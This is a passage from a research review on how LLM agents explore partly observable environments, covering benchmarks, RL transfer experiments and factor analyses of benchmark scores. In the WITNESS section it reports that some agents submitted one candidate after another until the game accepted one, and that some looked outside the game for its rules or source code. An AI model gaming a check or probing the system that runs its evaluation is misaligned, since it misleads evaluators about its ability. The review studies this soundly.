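Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e counts each use of the same connection between two cells after the first two uses, and n counts each visit to the same cell after the first two visits. When there are several destinations, a move that raises S is an error. For example, an agent in the middle of an already explored corridor can step up, back, down and back again. The last move is an error because it is the agent's third visit to the middle cell.

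Park and colleagues tested 13 models. Success was closely related to the exploration error rate (R² = 0.947 on a logarithmic scale) and almost unrelated to the error rate in using known information (R² = 0.006). The task design makes some link with exploration likely, since an agent can't complete a goal it hasn't found and wasted moves use up a limited budget. The result still shows that these models differed mainly in how well they searched.

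Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time, but in the second half of an episode, Gemini continued to enter new cells on its way to known destinations, while Opus tended to take familiar routes. In one example, Opus avoided unvisited cells even though going through them would not have made its route longer. The 100% success scores do not reflect this difference, but if those cells had contained something unexpected, only Gemini would have found it.

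Much apparently poor exploration may be due to poor record-keeping. The researchers gave the agent a summary of visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and subtasks ready to complete, all of which it could have worked out from its history. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.30 to 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 52% to 89%.

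In a smaller set of pasta-cooking tasks, replacing the random codes with familiar names such as "Tomato Pasta" raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 45%. Flash Lite's stayed at 25%, with more exploration errors and fewer errors in using the information it had. These differences are uncertain because each condition had only 20 episodes, but they suggest that background knowledge can help or hinder a search.

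### Knowing how much is missing

An agent may stop looking too early because it believes it has already found everything. SeekerGym tests this belief by hiding passages from Wikipedia articles and machine-learning research surveys and giving the agent only the abstract at the start. Its agents are told to look for information, so the test can't show whether they would do so unasked.

Without hints about what was missing, agents found at most 42.5% of the passages on Wikipedia and 29.2% on the surveys. *SeekerGym* probably understates how well the agents searched, because its threshold for matching a passage to a query is strict. For a query about a car's acceleration and weight, the threshold admitted a passage on acceleration but excluded one on body design and weight distribution.

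The information shown to the agent mattered more than the choice of model. When GPT-oss-20b saw its full record of queries and results, it found 30.2% of the Wikipedia passages. Removing repeated passages and old queries raised this to 42.5%, and showing the document's structure with the gaps marked raised it to 50.8%. The full record grew long and repetitive, and agents that relied on it soon began to write similar queries.

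In a separate test, six models received identical sets of passages and estimated what fraction of the document each set represented. All six guessed too high when almost all of the document was missing. Gemini-2.0-Flash often reported having nearly everything when it had very little, while GPT-4o-mini rarely reported this even when it was true. Overconfidence is therefore common at the start of a search, but it isn't a general trait of language models.

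Four of the six models would have done better by always guessing the average. GPT-oss-120b was the most accurate, but its estimates still needed a margin of 38 percentage points on either side to contain the true fraction 90% of the time. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the margin was 74 points, which is almost useless for a fraction between 0% and 100%. These are small or old models, and the question is difficult because the same document could be divided into passages in many ways. But an agent that makes such errors cannot reliably tell when to stop searching.

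### Prompting for diagnostic trials

If agents can explore but don't do so unprompted, a prompt might be enough to start them. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) tests this with InfoSeeker, a harness that prompts a model to run diagnostic trials before it plans. In one task, the model controls a simulated robot arm that always misses its target by the same offset. An ordinary agent sends the arm to (1, 2), hits an obstacle at (2, 2) and starts looking for a different path. InfoSeeker has the model test other positions first. A command to go to (0, 1) takes the arm to (1, 1), and a command to go to (1, 0) takes it to (2, 0). The model can then infer that the arm always lands one unit too far in the x direction, and it sends the arm to (0, 2) to reach (1, 2).

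The table compares InfoSeeker with the best of four other planning methods on the tasks with a hidden fault or unknown state.

| Task | Gemini Flash 2.0: other methods, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: other methods, InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with a constant error | 6%, 80% | 12%, 22% |
| Mixing paint in a dirty container | 60%, 80% | 76%, 78% |
| Mixing paint from mislabelled tubes | 6%, 14% | 10%, 36% |
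| Robot with reversed controls | 18%, 46% | 8%, 44% |
| One stack of blocks, unknown inventory | 22%, 62% | 20%, 34% |
| Several stacks of blocks, unknown inventory | 36%, 34% | 50%, 26% |

The trials usually helped, but by very different amounts. The gain of 74 percentage points that Fang and Ke emphasise comes from one task with one model. GPT-4o gained only ten points on the same task, and when there were several stacks of blocks, it did much worse than the best other method. Finding the fault isn't enough if the model can't then plan a long series of moves.

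Warning the model of uncertainty helped much less than prompting it to run trials. On the task with one stack of blocks, Fang and Ke gave the other methods the same description of possible problems that InfoSeeker received. With Gemini, the best of these methods succeeded 28% of the time, while InfoSeeker succeeded 62% of the time. In a longer test on this task, adding only the prompt for diagnostic trials raised success from 42% to 82%. The models could apparently investigate, but they didn't respond to a general warning by running an experiment. The gains may be smaller in ordinary work, because the tasks are small and the researchers built in the kind of fault that such trials reveal.

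### When looking costs something

Ignoring the surroundings can be sensible, because every command takes time and, with a commercial model, money, and the information may not be worth either. An agent that fetches the key from the canteen and leaves the other boxes shut has done what its user wanted. The Task2Quiz results can't refute this objection, because the tasks don't reward knowledge that the agent doesn't need.

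Looking around is much easier to justify when a solution has been planted, because opening the file takes one command and can replace dozens. On SWE-Bench, agents that used the solution typically did so around the 15th to 18th step, in the first quarter of the run, so agents that didn't use it could have skipped much of their work. Instructions to explore also raised gpt-oss-120b's scores on the original benchmarks, which contained no planted answers, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Whether that smaller gain justifies the extra steps depends on how much time and compute they take.

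Park and colleagues avoid the problem by counting as errors only moves that no reasonable strategy would include. An agent that goes straight to a known subtask makes no error, even if it passes up a chance to explore. Their measure can therefore identify incompetent searching, but it is little help in judging whether an agent explores enough. InfoSeeker counts diagnostic trials towards the same 100-step limit that applied to the other methods. On most of the faulty tasks, the benefit of the trials outweighed the steps they used.

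In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), an agent has to collect three key fragments in a grid and leave through a door, seeing only the 5 by 5 area around it. It can spend energy to see further for one step or to reveal hidden cells nearby. Up to 20% of the cells it sees may be misread, moves sometimes fail, and the rules change during the game. The prompt mentions the noise and the energy use but leaves the agent to decide when to spend energy on looking.

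On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of 50 games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each won 48%, GPT-5 mini won 34%, and Qwen3-235B, which ran without extended reasoning, won 2%. On the largest grid, the first four models won between 26% and 38%, and Qwen3-235B won none. Most of the differences among those four are small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-5 mini paid for information more often at the start than the other models. When it won on the largest grid, it took an average of 42 steps, compared with 85 for GPT-5.2, and lost far fewer points. Its early spending may have helped, but the averages include only games that each model won, and GPT-5 mini may have won mainly the easier ones. On the two smaller grids, it won less often than GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models.

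Qwen3, by contrast, spent much of its energy early in the game on triggering tiles with unknown effects and very little on looking. Acting on unknown things, as it did, isn't always a sensible way to explore. But nobody calculated how much information an ideal player would have gathered, so the results don't show whether any of the models gathered too little.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models and scripted strategies the same number of queries to find the best reward, so saving queries had no benefit. On every task and with every budget, the models did worse than simple strategies that explore first and then use what they have found. In a search for the highest point of a hidden landscape, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B often settled on a minor peak and spent most of its remaining queries nearby.

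Agents can explore too much as well as too little. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory, which they could use to test new candidates or retest promising ones. Three models spent most of the budget on retests, while another relied too readily on single readings on an artificial set of candidates. On that set, all five chose a worse final candidate than a basic scripted strategy. The models that retested too much had run short of new candidates worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced their retesting, and on real protein data it helped two of them choose much better candidates.

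## Training experiments: whether practice in one domain helps in another

Training experiments test whether skill at finding hidden rules is one general ability. Researchers train a model on one kind of task and measure whether it improves at another. If it does, the two tasks probably share something that a model can learn. Testing a finished model can't show whether the ability is general, because a model that does well at several kinds of task may have learned each of them separately.

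### Near and far transfer

*Near transfer* is improvement on new tasks of the same kind, such as switch puzzles with rules that weren't in the training data. *Far transfer* is improvement in another domain, such as office software after training on switches. Showing that blind probing is a general skill requires evidence of far transfer, but Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the evidence that RL generalises comes from new tasks within the training domain.

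A fair test must use rules that the model never saw in training. If the test puzzles only rearrange the switches under an old rule, the model can succeed by remembering that rule. The test also needs a control, such as a second copy of the model that trains for equally long on games whose rules are stated. Otherwise, an improvement could come from learning the answer format or from handling long tasks better. Because RL results vary between runs, researchers should repeat the training several times, not just the final test.

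### Path puzzles with hidden rules

In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hidden-rule puzzles and tested it on rules that were not in its training puzzles. The puzzles are based on the video game *The Witness*. An agent draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. The agent receives the board as text and can move in four directions, submit its path or start again. It also has to work out which direction each movement action corresponds to.

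When a submitted path breaks a rule, the software highlights the cells where the violation occurred. This gives the agent much more information than a bare "rejected" would, though it doesn't tell the agent what the rule is.

The researchers wrote some games using rules from *The Witness*, and an automated pipeline generated the rest. For each generated rule, the pipeline writes two separate implementations and compares them on test boards. It discards levels that random play or simple strategies can solve, and its filters removed 97% of candidate levels. It also picks levels on which plausible wrong rules fail, so an agent can't easily finish a game using a rule that only resembles the right one.

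There are 22 games for training, eight public games for validation and 17 private games for the final test. Four validation games combine training rules in new ways, while the other four and all the private games use rules absent from training. Each private game has 20 levels, and the first five introduce the rules on small grids. An agent gets up to 300 actions per level, and failing a level ends the game.

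The main score covers the first five levels and uses the action-efficiency measure from ARC-AGI-3. To score 100, a model must solve all five about as efficiently as members of the research team who didn't know the rules. Ning and colleagues tested 18 models five times on every private game. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Score on first five levels | Share of all levels solved | Games completed, out of 85 |
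|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.4 | 24% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 24% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 | 23% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 | 15% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 7% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.0 | 3% | 0 |

The best model's 24% score counts every level after the first failure as unsolved, including levels it never tried. Fable 5 solved an average of 4.9 levels per game before it got stuck. The grids grow after the fifth level, so many failures may come from trouble planning a long path rather than from missing the rule. The tests predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current scores are probably higher.

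The prompt tells the model to choose the most informative action, so the scores don't show whether it would probe unasked.

### How much the harness contributes

Ning and colleagues ran four of the models on the same private games in other harnesses. One replaced the text board with the raw 64 by 64 grid. A minimal one used the raw grid and also removed the memory and other support. Prime-Agent, an existing harness, let the model write and run code.

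| Model | Standard harness | Raw grid | Minimal harness | Prime-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 11.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 59.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The text board made almost no difference to Opus 5 but more than doubled the scores of the other three models. Kimi K3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 with the text board and lower without it, so the ranking of two models can depend on how the harness displays the puzzle.

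With code, the small Qwen model scored nearly as high as Opus 5 did without it. Programs did much of the solving by searching for valid paths, and some submitted one candidate after another until the game accepted one. When the researchers counted only levels whose winning moves the model had produced itself, Opus 5's score fell from 68.1 to 4.4. The lower score isn't an estimate of its ability without code, because excluding one level also removed credit for every later level in that game.

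Some agents in Prime-Agent also looked outside the game for its rules or source code, but none obtained privileged information. These attempts show that an agent asked to solve a puzzle may start investigating the system that runs it. Ning and colleagues describe the attempts without counting them, so there is little evidence of how strong this tendency is.

### Finding a rule and using it

A low score on these puzzles could mean that a model can't find the rules or that it can't use them. To distinguish between these, the researchers wrote a "rule card" plainly stating the true rules of each validation game and added it to the prompt. As a control, they used a text of the same length with general advice on testing hypotheses. Both texts also listed which action moves in which direction. All models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

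| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after RL | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |

With the card, Opus 5 solved all five levels in every run, so its main difficulty had been finding the rules. The untrained Qwen model scored only one point higher with the card than with the general advice. It couldn't turn a stated rule into a valid path, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it discovers rules. It might have used the card better with extended reasoning.

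In the last row of the table, the RL-trained Qwen model scored 27.5 points higher with the card than with the general advice, even though it often used up its output limit on reasoning and produced no plan. This suggests that training made it much better at acting on a rule. It may also have become better at finding rules, but acting on them better could explain much of its improvement on games where nobody told it the rules. The trained model's scores may be slightly too high because the researchers used these eight games to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

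### What training on hidden rules achieved

In each of 30 rounds of training, the model made eight attempts at each of the 22 training games. It earned 1 point for every level solved and a small bonus for completing a game, and lost 0.005 points each time the software prompted it for its next moves. It earned nothing for informative tests or for stating the right rule.

After 30 rounds of training, Qwen3.8-27B's score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and the number of levels solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. This is near transfer, since the rules were new but the kind of puzzle was the same. The gain was small in absolute terms. Both scores come from runs without extended reasoning. With it and a larger output limit, the untrained model scored 6.4 on the same games, so those settings helped at least as much as the training did.

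The smaller Qwen3.5-9B didn't improve, even on the games it trained on. RL works by comparing a model's better attempts with its worse ones, and there is little to compare when the model rarely gets past the first level. If a model hasn't learned the first task, its failure to improve on a second doesn't show that the two have nothing in common.

Ning and colleagues also tried giving extra credit to the step where the model first proposed a rule, if that rule was still in its notes at the end of a successful game. This worked no better than giving every step the same credit. The extra credit can also reward a mistake, because a false rule can stay in the notes if no level contradicts it.

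### Four tests outside the puzzles

The evidence for transfer beyond path puzzles comes from four existing benchmarks, which were run on both versions of the model with extended reasoning turned on. One of these benchmarks, Failing to Falsify, is Jhaveri and colleagues' number game.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Messages deciphered exactly | 73.8% | 78.6% | 4.8 |
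| PhysGym | Physical laws found | 44.7% | 48.1% | 3.4 |
| WILT | Wrong rules eliminated by the first five experiments | 86.3% | 88.6% | 2.3 |
| Failing to Falsify | Tests that conflict with the current guess | 50.7% | 55.4% | 6.1 |

(The last gain is larger than the difference between the two scores because it includes only the games that allow a matched comparison.)

The mean gain is 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). The intervals for CipherBank and WILT exclude zero. The interval for PhysGym just reaches zero and the one for Failing to Falsify includes it, so the largest gain is also one of the least certain. Only WILT and Failing to Falsify directly score the model's choice of tests.

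These figures describe the model after 20 rounds of training. After ten rounds, the mean gain was 1.6 points and its interval included zero. A second version, trained with the extra credit for surviving rules, gained 2.7 points after 20 rounds. All four gains are positive, but 4.1 points is the largest of them.

The experiment also lacks the most important control, a model given the same amount of RL on games with stated rules. Ning and colleagues compared the trained model only with the model before training, so RL on those games might have produced similar gains. The confidence interval doesn't account for this possibility or for variation between training runs.

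The four benchmarks all test rule inference or hypothesis testing in artificial problems, so they don't support the abstract's claim that the training transfers to "real-world tasks". Deciphering an invented cipher is very different from drawing a path on a grid, so the results are evidence of transfer between different kinds of rule-finding. They don't show that the model would discover more in an undocumented program.

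### Training on many games or only one

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained Llama-3.1-8B on a much wider mix of tasks. They used ten groups of games, including Twenty Questions, Mastermind, Battleship and murder mysteries. Their method, PAPRIKA, has the model attempt each task many times, then trains it to prefer its best attempt over a worse one.

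To test transfer, the researchers trained a model on nine groups of tasks and tested it on the tenth. One group was the bandit problem, in which the agent has 20 tries to find out which of several options gives the highest average reward. Training on the other nine groups raised its success rate on this problem from 42.25% to 62.25%, but when Mastermind was the group left out, training hardly helped. A bandit player mainly has to spread its tries sensibly and remember the results. Mastermind also requires working out exactly which codes remain possible, which may be harder to learn from other games.

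The model may have improved on the bandit task partly by learning to follow format instructions, because a badly formatted answer counts as a failure in games where a program gives the feedback, including this one. Some of the other tests are closer to near transfer. For instance, a model tested on Twenty Questions had trained on a game of guessing a hidden city.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) rewarded models directly for information gain in games of Twenty Questions. To score a question, the software had the model list up to 15 possible answers that fitted the replies so far, then calculated how many bits of information the question was expected to yield. The model also received a reward for guessing correctly and a small penalty for every question that was not a correct guess.

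The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate more than doubled on animals and plants, two categories absent from training. The researchers then had the trained models play the doctor in MediQ, a benchmark in which the doctor questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Hartmann and colleagues describe the smaller model's result as good transfer, but a gain of 0.9 points is too small to be strong evidence of that.

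Even the large gain in Twenty Questions may not come mainly from better questions. The smaller model had rarely made specific guesses before training, and afterwards it made them much earlier. The researchers also introduced the information reward only halfway through training and haven't yet separated its effect from that of the reward for winning.

Training can also make a model worse at tasks it wasn't trained on. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four text environments (online shopping, household tasks, a laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban), then tested it in the others. They repeated every experiment three times and used two starting versions of the model. Performance always improved in the training environment, but in the other environments it fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons. After training on Sokoban, for example, one version's success at shopping dropped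 from 34.4% to 15.0%.

Adding irrelevant text to the training observations reduced the damage. With it, the Sokoban model succeeded at 24.8% of the shopping tasks, still well below its starting score. Training first on examples from the remaining three environments also helped. The other version, which had done this, fell only from 38.3% to 34.0% on the shopping tasks.

PAPRIKA used the same base model, and its training didn't noticeably reduce the model's scores on standard language tests. A plausible explanation for the difference is that training on ten varied groups of games makes a model less likely to learn habits that work only in one environment. But the two teams also used different training methods and outside tests, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

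Puzzles may be a particularly poor source of general skill. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, finds strong transfer for mathematics, code and science but minimal benefit across domains for abstract logic. It attributes the difference to how much of each subject models had seen before RL.

### When training discourages exploration

RL can even reduce exploration in the environments it trains on. *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026) measured exploration as the share of checkpoints, such as places and objects to discover, that an agent reached. Qwen3-4B averaged 28.5% before RL and 18.8% after RL that rewarded only finished tasks.

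The researchers then mixed in practice at exploring, with one exploration attempt for every five attempts at a task. In exploration attempts, the agent was rewarded for the share of checkpoints it reached. Success at tasks rose from 73.9% with task-only training to 77.2% with the mixture. When the agent trained on the mixture could also explore before receiving its task, its success rate reached 79.5%. Exploring first made no useful difference for the agent trained only on tasks.

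The failed runs help explain the improvement. When agents trained only on tasks failed, 63.4% of their actions were repeats, and they never recovered from an error. In the failed runs of agents with mixed training, repeats fell to 24.9% and the recovery rate rose to 20.1%. Most of the improvement is near transfer, because the tests used the training environments and altered versions of one of them. The reward also depends on a list of things worth finding, which nobody would have for an undocumented program.

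Task training doesn't always reduce exploration. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% of the checkpoints without the special training, although Anthropic presumably trained it on many tasks. The decline may be limited to small models or to training on a few narrow environments.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how rewarding only the final outcome can leave an agent unable to learn to ask useful questions. Suppose an agent asks which medicines a patient takes, and the reply points to the right diagnosis. If the agent ignores the reply and gives the wrong diagnosis, training makes it less likely to ask that question again. But the agent can't learn to use good replies unless it asks questions that produce them. Weakness at either skill holds back the other, and Zou and colleagues call the result *information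 self-locking*.

In MediQ, a 7-billion-parameter model's rewards rose during training, but its questions revealed no more new facts than before. To test how much the answers mattered, every patient reply was replaced with "Unknown". The untrained model's score fell by about a quarter, from 41.25 to 30.50, and the trained model's fell by about a tenth, from 61.00 to 55.50. The trained model had become better at the task while relying less on what the patient told it.

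Their remedy labels each question by whether the reply revealed anything new, and shifts credit within each attempt towards the useful questions. It also labels each change in the agent's confidence by whether it moved towards the truth, and shifts credit in the same way. With both sets of labels, agents succeeded on 42.3% of attempts at a difficult troubleshooting task, compared with 21.3% under ordinary RL. The agents could evidently learn to ask better questions, but the ordinary reward hadn't led them to do so.

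In WITNESS, by contrast, rewards for outcomes alone produced some improvement at finding rules. A likely explanation is that the two tasks offer different shortcuts. In MediQ, the agent begins with a description of the patient, and the trained model answered more than half the questions correctly without any useful replies. The starting board in a path puzzle gives little information about the hidden rule, so an agent usually has to test something. If this is right, RL strengthens probing mainly when a task leaves no easier way to earn the reward.

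*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) instead trains agents to improve their results over several attempts at the same task, so an agent can benefit from an early attempt that fails but reveals something useful. This raised performance over ordinary RL by 11% on Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a shopping task, and the agents also did better on harder or unfamiliar tasks.

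### The untested link to dangerous abilities

Outside the training tasks, these teams tested their models mainly on other puzzles, household tasks, shopping, medical questions and standard language benchmarks. None tested whether training on harmless puzzles improved a model's reconnaissance or situational awareness, abilities that worry safety evaluators.

A suitable experiment would start from two copies of the same model. One would train on games with hidden rules, and the other would train for as long on the same games with the rules stated. The researchers would repeat both kinds of training several times, then test all the resulting models on existing security and situational-awareness tests. They would also need to check that the models trained on hidden rules had become better at finding rules, since WITNESS shows that a higher puzzle score can come from using rules better.

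The tests would have to be large to detect far transfer reliably, because the effect might be no bigger than the 4 percentage points in WITNESS. If a model starts with a success rate near 50%, detecting a gain of that size with 80% probability takes about 2,450 independent attempts by each copy. Giving both copies the same tasks could reduce that number.

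## Statistical comparisons: whether test scores point to one skill

Researchers can also look for a general exploration skill without training any models, by giving many existing models the same tests and checking whether those that explore well in one also explore well in the others. Models that score well on one AI benchmark tend to score well on others, but this holds for nearly every kind of test, and the published studies include very few tests of exploration, so they don't yet show whether exploration is a separate skill.

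### An invented example

Suppose five models take four tests. The switches and the hidden-rule games require exploration, while the algebra and law questions don't. Model A is the oldest and model E the newest.

| Model | Switches | Hidden-rule games | Algebra | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 20 |
| B | 24 | 16 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| C | 48 | 42 | 56 | 54 | 50 |
| D | 74 | 66 | 51 | 69 | 65 |
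| E | 77 | 63 | 86 | 94 | 80 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores on the two exploration tests correlate at 0.99, but scores on switches and algebra also correlate at 0.79.

*Factor analysis* looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain such correlations. It separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). A related method, principal component analysis, finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the total variation as possible. In this table, the first component captures 89% of the variation and weights the four tests similarly, so it is close to each model's average score.

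A dominant factor like this would show that one number predicts most of the scores. It wouldn't show that the models have one underlying ability, because a developer could produce the same pattern by improving algebra, law and puzzles separately. It also wouldn't show that the two exploration tests share anything that the other tests don't.

To find out, a researcher has to compare each model's test scores with the scores its overall average predicts. Model D averages 65, and the switches are as hard as the average test, so its 74 is 9 points better than expected. The hidden-rule games are 10 points harder than average, so its 66 is 11 points better than expected. Model B is 11 and 9 points worse than expected on the same two tests. The second component, which captures 10% of the variation, reflects this pattern. Someone who looked only at the first component, which captures 89%, would miss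 this evidence for a distinct skill. That skill might not be exploration, because the two tests could share something else, such as requiring many steps.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a formal version of this comparison, the bifactor model, in which each result depends on a general factor and on a second factor specific to one group of questions. Each group in the paper is a single benchmark, but looking for an exploration skill would require a group that contains several different exploration tests.

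### What studies of benchmarks have found

The table gives results from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

| Study | Sample | Variation explained by the largest factor or component |
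|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | The WILD dataset | Almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores on benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50% |

These percentages depend heavily on which tests are included. The 90% comes from five benchmarks that don't include MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. The same study found a correlation of only 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and a programming test. Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

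Not every study finds a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models, which found three factors (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning), and another in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to narrow sets of tests and differences in the models compared. Factors describe differences within a group of models, so adding new models can change the factors even if the tests stay the same.

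Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start by assuming a single dimension. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation within benchmarks that had more than 40 scores.

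One number is therefore a good summary. However, the formula has no term for a separate exploration skill, so such a skill could appear only in the prediction errors. Ho and colleagues found some specialisation in those errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

Epoch AI's second component shows a similar pattern. It has positive weights for office and computer-use tasks and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-ranking models on it are all versions of Claude. The component is only borderline significant, but it suggests that a developer's priorities can affect the scores.

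### Few tests of exploration

The 90% figure comes from five benchmarks made up of knowledge questions, mathematics problems and short programming tasks. None of them requires the model to investigate an environment it can only partly observe.

Ho and colleagues' list comes closer because it includes Balrog, a collection of games, and the Factorio Learning Environment, where agents build factories. Exploration can help in both, but so can planning and knowledge of the games. In Epoch AI's analysis, Balrog's weight on the general component was 0.27, close to the 0.30 for a set of difficult science questions. Factorio was among the main contributors to the second component, so it isn't clear that even these two game tests measure the same skill.

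Epoch AI's current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It includes Balrog and the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, but not ARC-AGI-3 or WITNESS. *Mystery Game Puzzles*, the benchmark whose title most suggests information gathering, shows the model a position and requires it to choose the single best move.

Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation to measure how similarly two benchmarks order the models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so it was only a little higher within a category. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so this comparison provides no evidence about exploration either.

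### ARC-AGI-3 and WITNESS side by side

At least five models have scores on both of two real tests of exploration, ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) and WITNESS (path puzzles with hidden rules). The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from the Standard harness, and the WITNESS scores come from Ning and colleagues' own harness.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | WITNESS, score on first five levels | WITNESS, share of all levels solved |
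|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.1% | 12.9 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8 | 12% |

(The Grok score comes from ARC Prize's general list, which mixes harnesses. It is probably a Standard score, since the model dates from August, before ARC Prize announced that it would report both.)

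The two tests rank the five models similarly. The rank correlation with ARC-AGI-3 is 0.8 for the first five WITNESS levels and 0.9 for the share of levels solved. If the rankings were unrelated, correlations at least this high would occur about one time in 15 and one time in 24, respectively.

The gaps differ greatly in size, though. Astra scored about 42 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 but only 1.2 times as high on the first five WITNESS levels. In September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and solved 23% of the WITNESS levels, which might suggest that its skill at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't carry over to WITNESS.

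But those two percentages measure different things. The 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is an action-efficiency score, while the 23% on WITNESS is the share of levels solved, counting every level after the first failure as unsolved. The closest WITNESS equivalent to the 62.7% is a score of 27.6, which uses a different human baseline. Nobody has put the two sets of games on a common scale of difficulty, so 27.6 on WITNESS could reflect as much skill as 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3.

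The choice of levels also affects which model scores higher. Opus 5 did slightly better than Astra on the first five WITNESS levels, but over all 20 levels Astra led by 11.3 to 9.4 and completed ten games to Opus 5's two. The later levels depend more on planning long paths, so Astra's overall lead may have little to do with finding rules.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the harnesses. Opus 5 scored 1.3 times as high as Opus 4.8 in Ning and colleagues' harness, which supplies a text board and a memory for rules. It scored 3.4 times as high in their minimal harness, which they describe as similar to ARC-AGI-3's, and about 20 times as high on ARC-AGI-3 itself. They didn't run Astra, the model with the largest discrepancy, in the minimal harness, so the same check isn't possible for it.

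Reasoning effort also differed. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 played ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short. Ning and colleagues used maximum effort.

A more useful comparison adds ARC-AGI-2, a test that needs no exploration. The model sees solved examples of a grid puzzle and applies the same rule to a new grid. ARC Prize lists best scores of 95.0% for the GPT-6 family, 92.5% for GPT-5.6, 90.4% for Opus 5 and 67.1% for Grok 4.6. For these four, the ranking on ARC-AGI-3 has a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking on ARC-AGI-2 and also with the ranking on WITNESS. The agreement between the two exploration tests, ARC-AGI-3 and WITNESS, therefore gives no sign of a shared skill beyond general ability, though four models are too few to rule one out.

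### Why scores can rise together

Newer models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI cites the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) through Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test. Age matters less in the comparison of ARC-AGI-3 with WITNESS, because all five models came out within a few months of each other. Grok 4.6 was the second newest but did poorly on both.

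The small number of models is a bigger problem there. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 1. If two exploration tests had a true correlation of 0.5 after accounting for general ability, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 30 models, and probably more in practice, because models from the same developer share data and training methods.

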